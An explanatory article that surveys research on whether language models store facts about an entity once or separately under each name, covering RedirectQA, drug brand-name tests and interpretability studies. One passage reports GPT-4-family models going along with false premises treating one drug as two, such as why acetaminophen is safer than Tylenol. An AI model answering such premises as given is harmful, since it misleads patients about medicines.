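# Whether language models store facts about entities once or separately under each name

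## What would it mean to store a fact once, or once for each name?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. During training it learns facts about the world, and it can later answer many questions without a database or search engine. The facts must therefore be stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. How they are stored is much less obvious, partly because most things worth knowing about have more than one name.

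The Brazilian footballer Pelé was born Edson Arantes do Nascimento in Três Corações. If a language model gives that birthplace correctly when asked about "Pelé", it may have stored the fact in one place that it can also reach from the birth name. Or it may have learned the fact for the string "Pelé" and then, separately or not at all, for the string "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two names to pose the problem.

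An *entity* is a particular thing that facts are about, such as a person, place, work or substance. A *surface form* is a string of characters that refers to it. The *canonical name* is the surface form that reference works treat as standard, such as the Wikipedia article title "Pelé", and every other name is an *alias*. Researchers usually write a fact as a *fact triple* of subject, relation and object, for example (Pelé, sport, football) or (Pelé, place of birth, Três Corações). These triples are about the man, but a model receives only strings.

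### How a transformer gets from a name to an answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that works on text in small pieces. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*. A common word is often a single token, while a long or rare name breaks into several, so "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" arrives as a run of fragments, none of which means Pelé on its own. Each token becomes a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and that vector passes up through a stack of layers that revise it as it goes. The vector at one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the revision in one line, here in plain notation:

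h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a(i, l) is what the layer's attention part contributes, and f(i, l) is what its MLP part contributes. The layer adds both contributions to the hidden state from the previous layer.

*Attention* moves relevant information from earlier tokens into the current one, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as its basic job. Attention lets the hidden state at the last fragment of "Nascimento" include information from "Edson" and "Arantes".

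The *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward layer") processes each position separately. These layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), so they are a natural place to look for facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) offers an influential interpretation of the layer as a lookup. In this interpretation, the layer compares the incoming hidden state with a large set of key vectors, and each comparison yields a coefficient that measures the match. It then multiplies each key's value vector by that coefficient and outputs the sum. A key responds to some pattern in the input, and its value pushes the model towards the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

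If that is roughly right, whether a model stores a fact about Pelé once or once for each name depends on the hidden states his two names produce. If those states are similar at some layer, both names can match the same keys and retrieve the same values. If they aren't, each name needs its own keys.

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. It picks up most of its facts there. *Fine-tuning* is shorter, later training on narrower data, such as questions paired with answers. In both stages, each training step adjusts the weights to make the correct next token more likely. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to store everything about one person in one place.

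### Three pictures

Under *shared storage*, the model has one record of Pelé's birthplace and can retrieve it from any of his names. Under *separate storage*, it has a different record for each name, and some names may have none. *Partial coupling* is the middle case, in which a fact learned or edited under one name only partly carries over to the others.

"Record" is a metaphor here, because a neural network has no rows or cells that each hold one fact. The record of a fact is whatever set of weights the model depends on to supply it. Both questions about Pelé use the same general machinery for reading English, but that doesn't count as sharing a record. The record is shared if the weights that supply "Três Corações" in particular are the same under both names. Partial coupling is looser than the other two pictures, since it describes effects that several arrangements could produce. Two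 records might overlap, or there might be one record that the model always reaches from the famous name and only sometimes from the birth name.

Different people can also share a name. Several other footballers have played as "Pelé", including a Portuguese midfielder born in 1987. Even a model that stores every fact separately under each name has to use the surrounding text to determine which Pelé a question is about.

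The choice between these pictures at first looked like an engineering decision. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) asked how a model could represent millions of entities when its vocabulary usually has fewer than 100,000 entries. They compared three methods. The first gives each entity its own symbol in the vocabulary. The second uses only the entity's name, which the model spells out token by token. The third represents each entity as a vector, so the model outputs a list of numbers and a search finds the nearest entity.

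They then trained models to memorise statements generated from Wikidata, a large public database of fact triples. Each method had a price:

| Representation | Best result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Own symbol | 97% of 5 million statements, 1 million entities | Too slow at 6 million entities |
| Name string | 90% of 10 million statements, 6 million entities | Long, rare names mostly failed |
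| Vector | 67% of 10 million statements, 6 million entities | Lower accuracy, though the best storage per parameter |

Symbols and vectors also require training text in which somebody has already marked which entity each mention refers to. Those marks give "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" the same symbol before training starts, so the model doesn't have to learn that both names refer to the same man. General-purpose language models read and write strings. If they have anything like a single symbol or vector for Pelé, it has to form inside the network during training, and whether it does is an empirical question. Heinzerling and Inui did not test this. They varied how the model represented the answer to a question, but they always used the answer's canonical name and never asked about an alias.

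In a second experiment in the same work, Heinzerling and Inui wanted to distinguish real memory for a fact from *rote memorisation*, which breaks when the wording changes, and from *generic association*, where the model produces "Hawaii" whenever it sees "Barack Obama", whatever the question. They had a model memorise 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O" and then queried it in other words. Before any fine-tuning on the new wording, recall fell from 98% to 35% for "S, who is from O" and to 20% for "S is from O". To rule out generic association, they also made the model memorise where the same people died.

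A model can also answer correctly by guessing from the name. If it answers "football" for any man with a Brazilian-sounding name, it will get Pelé's sport right under his birth name without identifying him as Pelé. Asking for his birthplace, Três Corações, is a much better test because it is very hard to guess.

### A fact can be stored and still out of reach

Suppose a model answers "Três Corações" when asked where Pelé was born, but "São Paulo" when asked the same question about Edson Arantes do Nascimento, his birth name. The model might have a record under "Pelé" and none under the birth name, or it might have a single record that the birth name fails to reach. Either would produce the same two answers. The second possibility is a serious one, because models often fail to produce facts that they have stored.

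The clearest demonstration comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). To control everything the model read, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people with six facts each. They pretrained a small model on biographies of these people, fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, and tested it on the other half. When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with varied wording and the facts in shuffled order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

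Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a simple classifier to read each fact off the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. In the single-biography model, the classifier could identify a person's employer only about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer appeared, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the varied version, it could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. So the single-biography model had tied the employer to the text before it, and the person's name alone was not enough to retrieve it. The three pictures leave out this possibility, that a fact can be stored without being tied to any name.

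Those experiments used small models and artificial people. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap between storing a fact and recalling it in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four differently built questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without first writing out their reasoning. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had otherwise missed. Some of the "encoded" facts may be good inferences, because a passage of about a hundred words gives a model a lot of help, although Calderon and colleagues screened out facts that a reader could guess from the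 passage. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish a fact the model never stored (an empty shelf) from one it stored but can't recall (a lost key).

*Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model's internal signals identify the right answer perfectly, but the model almost never generates it, no matter how many times one samples.

A hint can only partly settle whether a model has stored a fact. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions and asked for the word. One model answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21 when the word was "unilateralism", but was right 20 times out of 20 when told that the word began with "u". Across all the English words that models had failed to produce in 21 attempts, giving the correct first letter raised success by 50 percentage points over trying again without it. But Xia and colleagues concede that their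 controls cannot separate retrieving a stored word from searching for any word that fits both the letter and the definition, and they did not test proper names. The same doubt would apply if a model asked for Pelé's birthplace under his birth name answered "Três Corações" only after a hint.

A model that gives the right birthplace under both names may also have stored the fact either once or twice, since it could have learned it separately under each name. Two copies would be unsurprising for someone as famous as Pelé, whose biographies routinely open with his full name.

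### What each picture predicts

Besides asking the model questions, researchers can count how often each name occurs in the training text and check which count correlates with accuracy. They can also use *knowledge editing*, which changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer for a chosen fact, or attempt *unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Here is what each picture predicts for Pelé, assuming that each name reaches its record, whether shared or separate, and that each edit or deletion affects the intended record.

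| Test | Shared storage | Separate storage | Partial coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the birthplace under the birth name | Same answer as under "Pelé" | Correct only if the model learned the fact under the birth name too | Correct less reliably than under "Pelé", but better than separate learning would allow |
| Relate accuracy to how often each name occurs in training | Accuracy follows total mentions of the man under all his names | Accuracy follows mentions of the name in the question | Both counts matter |
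| Edit the birthplace under "Pelé" | New answer under both names | Old answer remains under the birth name | New answer appears under the birth name some of the time |
| Delete the birthplace under "Pelé" | Fact gone under both names | Fact intact under the birth name | Fact weaker under the birth name, but not gone |

The frequency test depends heavily on its assumptions. Without the one about access, its results are harder to interpret, because a model may have trouble retrieving a shared record from a rare name. Accuracy would then depend on both total mentions of the entity and mentions of the name in the question, even though the fact is stored once. The test can still provide evidence against strictly separate storage. Nishida and colleagues reason that if total mentions of the entity predict accuracy beyond mentions of the name in the question, the names are not independent.

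Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) turned the prediction into a standard check for knowledge editing, called subject aliasing, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit changes the fact (e, r, o) to (e, r, o\*), and e′ is another name for e, then (e′, r, o) should also change to (e′, r, o\*). In their example, an edit to the musician Prince's siblings should also change the siblings the model gives for "Prince Roger Nelson".

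Editing or deleting parts of a network can reveal more than questioning it, because this tests what the answers depend on. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a visible example, using two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second by the usual method to draw the same skull. The two pictures are effectively identical, so asking each network for the colour of any pixel would reveal no difference. But when the researchers changed individual weights in the bred network, the skull mostly stayed symmetrical, and one weight controlled how far the mouth opened. In the trained network, almost any change broke the symmetry. The bred network stores the pattern once and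 uses it for both sides of the face, while the trained network has separate pieces that happen to match.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be "equivalent observationally while disagreeing interventionally". A network that draws one skull is very different from a language model, so the experiment isn't evidence about how any model stores Pelé, but it does show why the method is useful. For example, two models might both answer "Três Corações" under both names. If we edit the birthplace to Recife under "Pelé" alone, and only one model then answers "Recife" under the birth name, the edit has revealed a difference that no amount of questioning beforehand would have found.

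Interventions can also mislead. An edit might change how the model reads the string "Pelé" without changing the stored record. The model would still answer Três Corações when given his birth name, so one shared record would look like two. An edit might also add a new record that both names reach while leaving two old ones in place, so two records would look like one. A clumsy deletion might damage everything the model stores about Brazilian footballers, and losing the fact under the birth name then wouldn't be evidence of sharing. Experimenters can detect this damage by checking whether the model still gives Pelé's other facts and the birthplaces of players like Garrincha. A misplaced edit is harder to detect from answers alone, and finding it requires tracing how the model processes the name through its layers.

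## Does a model's answer change when only the name in the question changes?

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question using two names for the same entity and compare the answers. Nishida and colleagues did this at scale with RedirectQA, a dataset they built from Wikipedia's redirects.

A Wikipedia redirect forwards readers to an article with a different title. Looking up "NYT", for instance, leads to "The New York Times". Editors also label many redirects by type, such as initialism, birth name or misspelling, so researchers can get a second name for an entity and see how the two names relate. Nishida and colleagues picked by hand 33 categories that clearly connect two names for the same thing, because some redirects don't. A book's title, for example, may lead to the article on its author.

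The facts in RedirectQA come from Wikidata and cover 16 relations, such as occupation and place of birth. The questions about each fact keep the same relation and correct answer, and only the subject's name changes. The dataset has 14,672 fact triples and 15,888 pairs of names, each matching a canonical name with a redirect name. All of these are names or misspelt names, not descriptions such as "the only man to win three World Cups".

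Nishida and colleagues asked 13 models the questions. Ten are research models with public training data: four sizes of Pythia, two of OpenSciRef and four of OLMo 2, from about 0.4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The others are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 30B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers gave each model 15 solved questions about other relations before the real one, and counted its answer as correct if it contained any accepted name for the right answer.

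### Which changes of name matter

A pair is *consistent* if the model gets both questions right or both wrong. Consistency depended heavily on the kind of redirect name:

| Kind of redirect name | Number in RedirectQA | Example | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | 4,928 | "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee" | Highest |
| Typical errors | 2,884 | "Stan Covaleski" for "Stan Coveleski" | Usually in between |
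| Alternative names and abbreviations | 8,667 | "Jack Back" for "David Guetta" | Lowest |

Initialisms like "NYT" were especially hard for the models. Long versions of a name were easier than most other alternatives, possibly because they keep some of the familiar words. A few names count as more than one kind of alternative. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, but no model was perfectly consistent. Rewording every question gave much the same pattern.

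Pythia-12B correctly called David Guetta a DJ but called Jack Back, Guetta's pseudonym, an actor. It also correctly called Stan Coveleski a baseball player, but called him an actor when one letter of his name was wrong. "Actor" seems to be the model's default answer for a person it doesn't recognise. But it gave Coetzee's birthplace as Cape Town with or without the full stops in his name.

A model's answer is more likely to stay the same when the new name keeps more of the original string. Separate storage predicts this if similar strings can trigger the same record. Shared storage also predicts it, because the model has to recognise the entity before it can use the record, and "J M Coetzee" is easier to recognise than "Jack Back".

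Before building RedirectQA, Nishida and colleagues ran a smaller diagnostic on PopQA, an older set of questions about entities of varying popularity. They added redirect names to it and tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs. The model was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of them. Here is the full breakdown:

| | Right under canonical name | Wrong under canonical name |
|---|---|---|
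| **Right under redirect name** | 4,285 | 608 |
| **Wrong under redirect name** | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The 23.7% figure makes the model look more consistent than it is. In almost half of the pairs, the model was wrong under both names. These pairs count as consistent but don't help determine whether the two names share a record. It is more useful to look only at the 7,106 pairs where the model was right under the canonical name. It got 2,821 of those, or about 40%, wrong under the redirect name.

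The 608 pairs in the opposite corner are more surprising, because the model failed under Wikipedia's title and succeeded under the other name. In an example from RedirectQA, Pythia-12B answered "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro played, but correctly answered "soccer" when asked about Pepillo II, the same man. Nishida and colleagues suggest that models don't always recall a fact best from the name Wikipedia prefers. That makes sense for a player whom most writers call by his nickname, but the model may also have guessed "soccer" from the sound of the nickname.

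### Are the flips only noise?

Models also change their answers for reasons unrelated to names. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) tested Llama-2-7B on facts written as stilted template sentences and as fluent translations. With the fluent versions, the model ranked the correct answer first for 59% of facts in Russian, up from 51%, and 67% in Czech, up from 58%. An unusual alias might make a question stilted in a similar way. Nishida and colleagues don't report how often an answer flips when the wording changes and the name stays the same, so we can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the wording.

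Redirect names are harder for this model, judging by the direction of the flips. If the two names were equally good and the flips were pure noise, right answers should turn wrong about as often as wrong answers turn right. In the PopQA diagnostic, switching to the redirect name turned 2,821 right answers wrong and 608 wrong answers right. Even if all 608 were noise, and noise spoiled another 608 right answers, that would still leave 2,213 pairs, or 15% of the total, in which the redirect name did worse.

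Some names are harder because they are ambiguous. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), a study of whether a model's hidden states group mentions of the same entity together, gives the example of "Obama", which can mean Barack or Michelle. If a model answers about the wrong Obama, its answer is not evidence of how it stores facts about the right one. Nishida and colleagues removed any redirect name that was also the main English label of something in Wikidata. This filter misses names that are only aliases of something else, as many initialisms are, so ambiguity may explain part of the trouble with initialisms.

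Pythia-12B was right on 49% of the PopQA pairs under the canonical name and 34% under the redirect name. If those successes were independent, it would have been right under both names in about 2,400 pairs, but it was right under both in 4,285. Separate storage could also produce a surplus like this, because some facts are easy to guess under any name and some people are famous under all of their names. Counting names in the training data avoids part of this problem.

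### Do mentions under other names help?

Imagine two footballers whose birth names each occur 100 times in a model's training text. Counting all the names each man goes by, the first is mentioned 1,000 times and the second 100,000 times. Suppose we ask the model where each man was born, using his birth name. If the model stores facts separately under each name, it should be equally accurate for both men, whereas if it stores them once per person, it should be more accurate for the second.

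Nishida and colleagues ran a statistical version of this comparison on the ten models with public training data. They used a program called DBpedia Spotlight to mark mentions of entities in the text and link each one to a Wikipedia article. For Pythia and OpenSciRef, the text was the Pile, which has roughly 300 billion tokens. For OLMo 2, it was a 10% sample of the documents in its main pretraining mixture.

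This gave two counts for each question. The *entity count* is the number of links to the entity under any name. The *name count* includes only the links whose text exactly matches the name in the question. Nishida and colleagues took the logarithm of both, so that going from 10 mentions to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. They averaged accuracy over the two wordings of the question, so it is 0, ½ or 1.

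Both counts correlated with accuracy in every model. But the two counts also rise and fall together, since a person with many mentions tends to have many under each name, and either count could be borrowing its correlation from the other. A *partial correlation* deals with this. It measures how far two quantities move together after removing whatever a third can predict about each of them by a straight line. With E for the log entity count, N for the log name count, A for accuracy and r for an ordinary correlation, the formula is:

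r(E, A | N) = [r(E, A) − r(E, N) × r(N, A)] / √[(1 − r(E, N)²) × (1 − r(N, A)²)]

In an invented example, the entity count correlates with accuracy at 0.5, the name count correlates with accuracy at 0.4, and the two counts correlate with each other at 0.8. For the entity count, the numerator is 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.18 and the denominator is about 0.55, so the partial correlation is about 0.33. For the name count, the numerator is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. The name count's link with the entity count accounts for all of its 0.4 correlation with accuracy.

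If the name count instead correlates with accuracy at 0.5 and the entity count at 0.4, the partial correlation for the entity count is zero. This is the result to expect if the model stores facts strictly separately under each name.

The real values, across the ten models, were these:

| Questions | Entity count, with name count held fixed | Name count, with entity count held fixed |
|---|---|---|
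| All | 0.064 to 0.150 | 0.042 to 0.098 |
| Canonical names only | 0.102 to 0.197 | −0.084 to 0.010 |
| Redirect names only | 0.065 to 0.151 | 0.033 to 0.114 |

The entity count had a positive, statistically significant partial correlation in every model and every row. For canonical names, the name count added essentially nothing. Nishida and colleagues therefore reject the idea that models store facts entirely separately under each name.

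For redirect names, both counts usually mattered, which fits either partial coupling or a shared record that the model doesn't reliably retrieve when given a rare name. Comparing model sizes doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the entity count's partial correlation for these names rose with size in Pythia (from 0.091 to 0.146) but fell in OLMo 2 (from 0.125 to 0.065).

### How much the correlations can bear

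These correlations are weak. The square of a partial correlation is the share of the remaining variation in accuracy that the count accounts for, so 0.2 means 4% and 0.06 means less than 0.5%. With more than 4,000 questions, even a correlation just above about 0.04 is statistically significant. The questions also aren't fully independent, since many ask for the same fact under two names.

The correlation could be weak even if all of an entity's names shared a single record of each fact, because accuracy on a single question can take only three values, some relations are much easier to guess than others, and the counts are rough. The test of strict separation is whether the true correlation is above zero, but there are a few ways it can be positive without any sharing.

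The most worrying problem is error in the name count. Entity linkers miss mentions, and they may miss obscure aliases more often than famous names. Suppose that accuracy under "Jack Back" depends only on how often the model saw "Jack Back", but the linker counts those mentions poorly. Guetta's total count would then carry some information about the true number, so it would show a positive partial correlation even if the model stored facts completely separately under each name. Nishida and colleagues repeated the analysis using only redirect names with more than ten linked mentions, and the entity count kept partial correlations of 0.071 to 0.165. This rules out the very rarest names as the source of the effect, but miscounting could still explain it if the linker also misses many mentions of more common names.

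Overlap between names is another possible explanation. Most writers who mention J. M. Coetzee more than once switch to "Coetzee", which raises the entity count but not the count for "J. M. Coetzee". Those mentions also train the model on part of the full name. This could explain why the entity count does so well for canonical names, in which case the coupling would come from shared letters. A stronger test would use only pairs with no word in common, such as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", but the published analysis pools all kinds of redirect name.

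Neither count measures how often the text states the fact itself. A rare birth name probably appears most often in biographies, next to the person's birthplace and occupation, and famous people have more detailed biographies.

The analysis covers only a small part of RedirectQA because Nishida and colleagues had to drop every question whose name the linker never found. This left 4,284 of 30,560 combinations of fact and name for the models trained on the Pile and 4,356 for OLMo 2. The dropped names are presumably the rarer ones, for which models seem most likely to have separate records or none.

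Fully separate storage still seems unlikely to me as an explanation for results that go in the same direction in all ten models, but the frequency evidence alone isn't enough to support that conclusion.

### Asking the model whether two names match

Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B about the names directly, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For every true pair, they made two false ones, either by changing one letter of a name or by swapping in a similar entity. The model accepted 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

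This result is weak evidence against shared storage, because the model may link the names even though it mostly answered "no" when asked whether they matched. It did no better than chance on spelling variants, although its factual answers were most consistent across those variants. If it can give Coetzee's birthplace with or without the full stops in his initials, it can evidently treat the two spellings alike even when it can't confirm that they match. Some of the false pairs are also questionable, because a name with one letter changed at random is arguably still a misspelling of the original.

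### Drug names

Most medicines have a generic name, such as acetaminophen, and one or more brand names, such as Tylenol. Patients often use the brand name, so a model that can state a drug's dangers only when given the generic name could harm them.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*. They took multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced generic drug names with brand names. Physicians checked the replacements and removed questions that no longer made sense. The remaining 726 questions form a dataset called RABBITS.

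Across 23 models, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average. Llama-3-70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%, Claude 3 Opus from 86.1% to 81.6% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%, while Gemini 1 Pro improved by 4 points. The larger models lost points when a question required linking a brand name to its generic name, even though they could match the two more than 97% of the time in a separate multiple-choice test.

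Name frequency could be part of the reason. In the Pile, the median generic name occurs about 28,000 times and the median brand name 19 times. Gallifant and colleagues put more weight on *contamination*, meaning that the exam questions were already in the training data. A model could then recall the original wording, and a new drug name would disrupt that recall. They found that 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones overlapped with Dolma, a public training collection. However, the drop was larger on MedMCQA, and if memorised questions were the main cause, one would expect it to be larger on MedQA. Their better evidence is that two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, which ranked near the top of a medical leaderboard, lost 14 and 15 points after the swap, against 7 for the original model. This suggests that fine-tuning had fitted them to the exams' wording.

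Generic names also contain clues that brand names lack. The World Health Organization standardises many of their endings; for example, "-cillin" marks a penicillin-type antibiotic. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, on invented drugs such as "dimicillin". It found that models often described these as real medicines of the class that the ending implies. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports the results for one of the ten, Olmo 3 7B. For 51–59% of real drugs, the model's answers barely differed from those it gave about made-up names, and for another 12–18% they depended mainly on the ending.

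In RABBITS, replacing a generic drug name with a brand name also removes a hint about what the drug is. A model that inferred from "-cillin" that a drug was an antibiotic didn't need a stored fact about that drug, so its failure under the brand name doesn't show that it stores facts separately under each name.

A more recent test uses drug interactions instead of exam questions. In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to predict whether two drugs interact and tested it on drugs whose interactions it had not seen in fine-tuning. For 556 pairs, they replaced both drugs' names with synonyms from DrugBank, a drug database. When the prompt contained only the names, the model gave the same yes-or-no answer before and after the change 73.0% of the time. When the prompt also listed facts about each drug, such as the enzymes that process it, agreement rose to 84.6%.

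The second figure is weak evidence about storage, because the model could answer from the listed facts, which stayed the same. The 73.0% is more relevant, and it is low for a question with two possible answers. But this small model was not good at the task even with the standard names. When it compared a recorded interaction with a pair that had none on record, it ranked the recorded interaction higher only 69% of the time with standard names and 64% with synonyms. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the model had no strong preference between the two answers.

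A model may link two names to the same entity and still fail to use that link when it answers. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests that treated one drug as two, along the lines of asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, although earlier tests had shown that they could match such names almost perfectly. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 and explained that the drugs were the same.

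The name a model uses also varies with the drug and the reader. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, counted drug names in models' replies. Among replies that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline under any name, 16.5% of those to clinicians and 35.3% of those to patients used the brand name Zoloft. For lisdexamfetamine, the brand name Vyvanse appeared in 76% of replies across all audiences.

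### Newer models

None of these studies tests a 2026 frontier model by swapping real aliases. RedirectQA's only proprietary model is a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, and Mo and colleagues tested newer models, but with invented drugs. The 40% loss for Pythia-12B is therefore a poor guide to current systems, which probably handle well-known aliases far better. Their performance on rare aliases is harder to predict.

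Newer models would also be harder to test, because a model that reasons before it answers can write down that Jack Back is David Guetta and then answer the question about Guetta. It would give the same answer under both names even if it had stored the fact under only one, so a test of storage would have to stop it from writing out the connection between the names first.

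## Do different names for one entity lead to the same internal state?

Answers alone can't settle whether "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" share a record, so it helps to examine how the model gets from the name to the answer. Most research on these steps of recall used only one name for each entity, but it shows where two names would have to converge if they shared a record.

### The route from a name to a fact

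In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which hidden states carry the information a model uses to recall a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its original value. If "Seattle" became likely again, that state had carried information needed to recall the fact.

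Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject while the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

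The last token of a name matters because each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the final fragment of "Nascimento" is the first position where the model has read all of Pelé's birth name. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that attention in the earliest layers has a strong effect at this position in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and suggests that the model is combining the pieces of the name there. In line with this, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) could regenerate whole multi-token names from hidden states in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. Their result also suggests that the states for "Pelé" and his birth name can't be identical, since each would contain enough information to spell out its own name.

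Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the later steps of recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They converted hidden states into rankings of words, as the model does with its final layer, to see what the states contained. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words at the last token of a name also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

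In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the name comes before the relation, so the model adds these associations to the name's hidden state before it has processed the relation. Attention then carries the relevant association to the last position, where the model produces its answer. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that position to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. In 68% of prompts, the right answer ranked first in the contribution of at least one attention layer, whereas in the name's hidden state it ranked only about 1,000th on average.

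Later work suggests this route is less universal. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-style models but finds that recall depends more on attention in Qwen-based ones. Even in the GPT models, Geva and colleagues found attention components whose own weights linked a token of the name to the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as a sum of separate contributions, some of which depend on the relation and hardly at all on the subject. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the layers where tracing appears to locate it. The route therefore helps explain how certain models recall facts, but it doesn't show where a fact is stored.

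Two names for one entity can lead to similar internal states whether the model stores a fact once or separately under each name, so we also need to know when and why the states became similar. If the states for Pelé's two names become similar before the MLP layers add his birthplace, both names can trigger the same lookup, which is shared storage. But each name might instead trigger its own lookup, and both lookups might add "Três Corações". The states would then become similar afterwards, because two separate records had the same contents.

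### Do mentions of one entity cluster together?

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues measured this similarity in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. They ran about 165,000 sentences mentioning 7,877 entities through five models: GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They repeated each sentence in the input and read the hidden state at the last token of the name in the second copy, so that the state could also reflect words that came after the name in the sentence.

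They averaged the states for each entity to find its centre, then assigned every state to the nearest centre. *Purity* is the share of states in a cluster that belong to its most common entity. *Inverse purity* is the share of an entity's states that end up in its own cluster. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

A hypothetical dataset has ten mentions of Garrincha and ten of Pelé, eight of them as "Pelé" and two under his birth name. Every state is nearest the right centre except the two for the birth name, which are nearest Garrincha's. Pelé's cluster contains only his states, so its purity is 1. It contains eight of his ten states, so its inverse purity is 0.8 and its F1 is about 0.89. Garrincha's cluster contains twelve states, including all ten of his, so its purity is 0.83 and its inverse purity is 1.

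Sakata and colleagues looked separately at ambiguous names, such as "Oxford" for both the city and the university, and at entities with varied names. They measured variety by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another, relative to the length of the longer name. Each model's overall score summarises its F1 across the whole range of difficulty. At their best layers, the models scored 0.80 to 0.89 on ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.84 on varied ones. In Llama-2 7B, the scores changed with depth:

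| Layer | Ambiguous names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any processing) | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 32 (last) | 0.88 | 0.64 |

At layer 0, the internal state depends only on the token, so it is the same for the country Georgia and the US state of Georgia. By layer 8, the internal states for the two places form separate clusters. Over the same layers, the internal states for different names of one entity become more similar, but they become less similar again in later layers. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this is because the later layers are involved in predicting the next word, which interferes with grouping by entity.

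Very different names for the same entity remained difficult. The basketball club Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés", had an F1 of only 0.5 in Llama-2 7B.

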